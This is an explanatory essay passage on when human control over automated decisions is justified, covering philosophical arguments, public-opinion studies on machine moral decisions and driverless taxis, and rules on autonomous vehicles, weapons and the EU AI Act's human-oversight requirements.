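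Liu and Xu would give people more authority over machines as the risk of the work rises. They would let machines do routine work such as data entry alone. In work such as content moderation, machines could make proposals under human supervision. In surgery and the use of weapons, machines should only assist people, who make the final decision. But risk alone is a poor guide to how much human control is needed. Lives depend on the adjustments that antilock brakes make many times a second, and nobody wants a person to approve each one.

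It also seems to matter whether a decision weighs one person's interests against another's, and whether it singles out someone who could reasonably demand to know why. On this definition, a decision is ethically sensitive if it puts basic rights at stake and has at least one of these two features. Braking as hard as possible for a pedestrian has neither. Giving a cyclist more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic has the first, because it shifts danger from one person to another. Refusing someone parole, or shooting at them, usually has both.

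So driving involves some ethically sensitive decisions, but people can settle most of them in advance as general policies. Liu and Xu likewise think that society, not programmers alone, should decide how a car ranks the safety of passengers and pedestrians. Most trades are not ethically sensitive, and neither is the path of a factory robot's arm. But the limit on how hard the arm may press against a worker is sensitive, because whoever sets it must weigh the worker's safety against the factory's output.

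### If the machine could make moral judgements

"However good the machine" could refer only to speed and accuracy, or also to moral judgement. Greater speed and accuracy do not answer the arguments from responsibility and dignity, but moral judgement might.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. The first argument is about what machines can do, so technical progress could weaken it. It applies best to programs that follow written instructions, whereas language models learn from examples and can discuss moral problems that no programmer foresaw. How well they judge those problems has to be tested. Progress is less likely to weaken the second argument, because a machine could give the right answer every time without caring about anyone. But people often accept correct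 decisions from officials who don't care about them.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's as incoherent. Roughly, the objection is that critics imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. The weapon can be responsible if its decisions are genuine, and otherwise the decisions are really those of the people who designed and deployed it. This objection may be too hasty, because a machine can choose in ways that nobody predicted and still understand nothing.

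The objection does raise a problem for anyone who demands human control however capable the machine is. A machine with full moral judgement might be able to answer for its own decisions, which would close Sparrow's responsibility gap. It might also recognise people as people, which would weaken the argument from dignity. But such a machine would be close to a person itself, and controlling it completely could then actually be wrong, as well as symbolise something wrong.

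The tracing condition requires a human who understands the system, so it applies however capable the system is. Greater capability may even make the condition harder to meet, if the system becomes too complex for anyone to understand. But because the condition is a definition of human control, it does not establish that people need such control.

The best remaining argument is probably political. People accept a judge's ruling partly because their community appointed the judge and can change the law. A stranger would have no right to take over the court just because he was wiser, and neither would a machine. But a community could appoint the machine, and on this argument people would then need to control only the appointment and keep the power to reverse it.

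## What the public and the law demand as machines improve

If people demand human control only because they distrust immature machines, the demand should fade as the machines improve. If they demand it on principle, it should persist even among people who accept that the machine outperforms a person. Psychologists have tested this with hypothetical cases, and driverless taxis now allow a test in real cities.

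### Moral decisions by machines

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies with online volunteers, mostly in groups of about 240. In most studies, each volunteer read about a grave decision made by either a person or a computer, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it.

| Decision | Made by a person | Made by a computer |
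|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The computer scored lower even when the child recovered. In another study, a successful missile strike raised the ratings of both the officer and the computer but did not significantly narrow the gap between them. Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion does not depend on bad results.

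A single good result is weak evidence of reliability, though. The surgery had a 5 percent chance of killing the child, so it would usually succeed even if the computer chose patients badly. Someone who objected to the computer after a success might still have expected it to do worse than a doctor over many cases.

The ninth study is a better test because it told volunteers the success rates. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of volunteers chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent gave up human control and chose the computer. The other 28 percent preferred a doctor who failed five times as often. They come closest to holding the principled claim, although some may have doubted the figures.

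In a second version, each volunteer rated only the doctor or only the computer. The computer again scored lower (2.49 against 2.94), and a success rate of 95 rather than 75 percent made no significant difference for either. When asked who may decide, people seem to think about the decision-maker's standing and pay little attention to performance, unless they have to make a direct comparison.

Volunteers objected partly because they thought computers cannot fully think or feel. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. People were more willing to have it advise a doctor. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor who took the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone.

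The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments, with 2,604 participants, on AI moral advisers. Participants especially distrusted utilitarian advisers, those that judged actions by their total benefit. Changing how an AI reasons might remove this kind of distrust, but making it more accurate would not.

### How much safer a driverless car must be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a driverless car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. Only 11 percent would ride in a driverless car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver. Earlier RAND research estimated that introducing driverless cars at that level of safety, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save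 hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

People's opinion of their own driving explains part of the demand. The typical participant thought 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Participants who rated their own driving higher also demanded more of the car.

In another of the studies, 1,925 online workers wanted, on average, a driverless car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent. People also want a stranger who drives them to be well above average, so only the extra 11 points of the demand are specific to machines. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants then rated themselves lower and demanded less of human drivers, but about as much of driverless cars as before.

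Even so, someone who would ride in a car that is safer than 79 percent of drivers has set a high performance standard that a good enough car could meet. They are not insisting on a human driver.

Waymo's record on city streets, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, ought to satisfy many of these people. Most Americans haven't heard of such a record or don't believe it. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, 65 percent thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7 percent chose a driverless car. We therefore can't tell from their opposition what they would want from a machine they believed to be safer. They may also have been thinking of companies other than Waymo.

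The poll also found concern about jobs, a reason for keeping drivers that doesn't depend on distrust or moral principle. Asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 percent chose technical malfunctions, and the same share chose job losses among drivers, which better software would make worse.

### Opinion where the taxis operate

Support for robotaxis is higher where they already operate. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52 percent of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. Residents of big cities may have been more favourable before the cars arrived, so repeated polls in the same place are more informative. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the San Francisco political group GrowSF, found that support for driverless taxis among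 the city's voters rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025.

Familiarity may explain the rise, and so may the departure of Cruise, whose cars had caused much of the trouble in 2023. Better driving by Waymo's cars probably does not, because their advantage over human drivers in injury crashes hardly changed over those years.

Enthusiasm was lower in a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll that worded the question differently. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 39 percent had mixed feelings and 18 percent were negative, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

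Having driverless cars on local roads does not always convince people that they are safe. In early 2026, LABarometer, a survey by the University of Southern California, asked 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County how safe various kinds of transport were from accidents. Only 9 percent rated driverless cars safe or very safe, compared with 12 percent for Uber and Lyft, a difference that could be due to chance. Just 5 percent of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year.

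Opinion is less favourable in places with few or no robotaxis, and in the United States it has barely changed. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reports a poll of 8,418 adults in nine European capitals, of whom 37 percent supported driverless vehicles and 35 percent opposed them. In YouGov's May poll, 29 percent of Americans said they would feel safe as passengers, compared with 25 percent in an earlier YouGov poll, a difference within the usual margin of error. According to UPI, Gallup found that the share of Americans who see driverless vehicles as the safest option fell from 18 percent in 2018 to 13 percent.

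Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Nervous people avoid driverless taxis in the first place, so the ride itself may explain only part of the gap.

Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Three in four wanted to be able to take control manually if something went wrong, and past riders wanted this as much as those who had never ridden. Past riders were also about three times as likely as others to trust AI in transport, which makes this the best polling evidence that a wish for human control can persist as trust grows.

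The survey result is still not clear evidence for the principled claim. The question was about control when something goes wrong, which is a worry about failure. Respondents could also agree without giving anything up, whereas real manual control would require a passenger who is sober, licensed and paying attention. Passengers in Waymo's taxis cannot take over the driving, and many people who say they want that option evidently ride without it.

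### Blame shared with a machine

Asking people whom they blame after a crash is another way to find out what they expect of human supervisors. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) used stories about cars with a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a person or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, either because the backup wrongly swerved from the main driver's safe course or because the backup failed to correct the main driver's mistake.

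When only one of a car's two drivers made a mistake, people blamed a machine about as much as a person. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the person, by 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study (786 participants) and 13 in the second (382). The presence of a person seems to have lowered the blame on the machine. A machine that drove into a pedestrian was rated 68 for blame if its backup was another machine and 57 if the backup was human, although it behaved identically in both cases. The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

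Awad and colleagues infer that juries might go too easy on the makers of cars that share control with a driver, so national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. The result also gives companies an awkward incentive to add a human supervisor, since doing so can protect them from blame even if the supervisor prevents few crashes. This is how Elish's moral crumple zones come about.

These attitudes don't determine what is right. People can be mistaken about the facts, as most of YouGov's respondents probably were about Waymo, and they can blame the same error differently for no good reason. But under the political argument for human control, the legitimacy of handing decisions to a machine depends partly on their views. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, three-quarters said that communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. In California, state agencies make most of those decisions.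 They approved paid driverless service throughout San Francisco in August 2023, a month before the poll in which 51 percent of the city's voters opposed it.

### The reasons behind the rules

Lawmakers usually have to state a rule's purpose, so their reasons are easier to classify than voters'. The table sorts the main rules and proposals by whether they keep people involved because machines are unreliable or for a reason that would still apply if machines became reliable.

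| Rule or proposal | Role left to people | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| US transport policy, 2018 | Nobody has to drive | Performance: automation could make roads safer |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | A company answers for how the car drives | Performance: the car must match a careful, competent driver |
| California's rules, 2026 | Officials can restrict a fleet, and its company must answer the police | Present unreliability |
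| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Commanders exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Mostly unreliability, with some concern for legal responsibility |
| Red Cross proposal on unpredictable weapons | A ban | Unreliability |
| Red Cross proposal on weapons that target people | A ban | Mostly principle |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trained people can override or stop the system | Mostly risks to safety and rights |
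| EU AI Act on courts | A human makes the final decision | Principle |

Market rules belong with the first kind of reason, since their limits and kill switches exist to contain errors.

### Driving without a driver

In 2018 the US Department of Transportation published AV 3.0, a policy in which it no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) note in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the policy was guidance rather than formal law, and that some states still required safety drivers. AV 3.0 is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that federal officials treated the driver as a means to safety that better technology could replace.

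Britain wrote the same idea into law. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the principles for approving self-driving cars to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each approved car drives. The Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, though they must take over when the car issues a valid request. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime.

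Because the Act names in advance who will be held responsible, it deals with both the unfair blame that Elish describes and the leniency towards machines that Awad and colleagues found. It does less about slow takeovers, because it still relies on a person to respond when the car signals them to take over. The government planned to apply most of the Act from the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot taxi services before then.

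California is allowing more kinds of driverless vehicle while tightening its control of the companies that run them. The rules it adopted in April 2026 let companies apply for permits for heavy driverless trucks, which the state had previously excluded. The rules also require companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and let officials restrict part of a company's operations, as they did in the November freeway order. Until July, police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but they can now send a notice to the company.

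All of these measures respond to things the cars do badly, and officials can relax them as the cars improve. No one involved in this regulation claims that passengers have a right to a human driver. The strongest lasting opposition is about jobs. Unions that represent drivers have lobbied for tighter limits, and they would still object if the cars had a perfect safety record.

### Judgment and control in war

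Directive 3000.09 has been the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has said that what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. A person may exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive therefore does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often describe it that way.

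American diplomats have defended choosing "judgment" over "control" by arguing that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises little judgment. They added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation".

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how it will perform. The directive relies mainly on indirect control. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts, and senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. If a weapon cannot carry out an attack as its commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask an operator, so direct control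 is the fallback. A driverless taxi that stops and calls remote assistance works similarly, so American policies on cars and weapons differ less than their wording suggests.

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which is a concern about reliability. Its requirement for human judgment is closer to a matter of principle, because it has no end date and the people who authorise an attack must follow the laws of war however accurate the weapon is.

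The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons, and it keeps its reasons for each ban fairly separate. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, a problem that better engineering could solve. The second would cover weapons that target people directly. The Committee supports this ban partly because it thinks a machine should not decide who lives or dies, an ethical objection that better engineering would not answer. For the remaining weapons, which would mainly attack objects such as incoming missiles, it proposes human supervision and limits on where, when and for how long they operate.

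Governments have not accepted either ban. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The next month, members of the main treaty on inhumane conventional weapons met in Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

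On 21 November they settled for a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The compromise leaves open whether the instrument will object to weapons because they are unpredictable or because they target people. States could satisfy a rule against unpredictable weapons by building more predictable ones, but a rule against targeting people would bind them whatever they built.

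Governments may have reasons of both kinds for being stricter about weapons than about cars. A taxi company can collect evidence over hundreds of millions of miles on streets where most people aren't trying to make its cars fail, while an enemy will look for the situations in which a weapon fails. Weapons, unlike cars, may also kill people when they work as intended.

### A developer refuses

In early 2026, the difference between the two reasons came up in a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

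Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different kinds of reasons for excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In a February statement, he said that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. If that research succeeded, this objection would no longer apply. But he objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Greater accuracy would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it, because a more accurate system would be better at watching everyone.

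The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a supplier dictate how it used what it bought. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. On weapons, the two sides disagreed more about who had the authority to decide than about whether people should stay involved. Amodei based his case for limits on what his company knew about its models' failures, while the department based its claim to decide on its accountability to elected leaders.

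OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department at about the same time. OpenAI says the contract bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This protection is limited because the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment rather than human control of each attack, and the department can rewrite it.

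### Oversight in hiring, medicine and the courts

The European Union's AI Act applies one rule to many kinds of decision. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include programs that rank job applicants, many that help doctors diagnose patients and some that assist judges. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

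- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For most systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

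These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how the duties work in practice.

The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The amount of oversight should match the risk, so a better system might need less. But the article does not exempt systems that outperform people, which suggests that lawmakers either did not expect such systems or wanted a person present anyway. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Similarly, the EU's data protection law generally gives people a right not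 to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means, however accurate, with exceptions for consent, certain contracts and specific laws.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has made the most direct attack on such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

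1. The policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. Experiments show that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to tell which is which.
3. So the policies allow harmful algorithms into use with a safeguard that does not work, and leave front-line staff to take the blame.

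The evidence on human supervisors mostly supports the second step. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when given wrong advice, despite their training. A second person confirming a face match may simply trust the first. Supervisors are also short of time. A recruiter reviewing 300 automated rejections in three hours has 36 seconds for each.

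Green's conclusion may be too sweeping for some jobs. People who are better at a task than the machine can still improve its results, and a safe way to stop a system is useful even if the person in charge misses subtle mistakes. Article 14 also requires more of developers than many of the policies Green examined, because they must build a system that people can oversee. A company could test whether people can do so by planting errors before release.

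Green would make that kind of evidence compulsory. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, and then show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before approving it. An agency that could not show that its staff catch errors would have to improve the system, redesign the job or give up the algorithm.

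His criticism is strongest against rules that keep people in place to catch a machine's errors, because those rules have no purpose if people don't catch them. Other rules require a judge to decide because defendants are owed a human judgment. That reason holds even if the judge is no more accurate than the program, but only if the judge actually decides. A judge who signs whatever the program recommends gives the defendant neither a human judgment nor protection against the program's errors.
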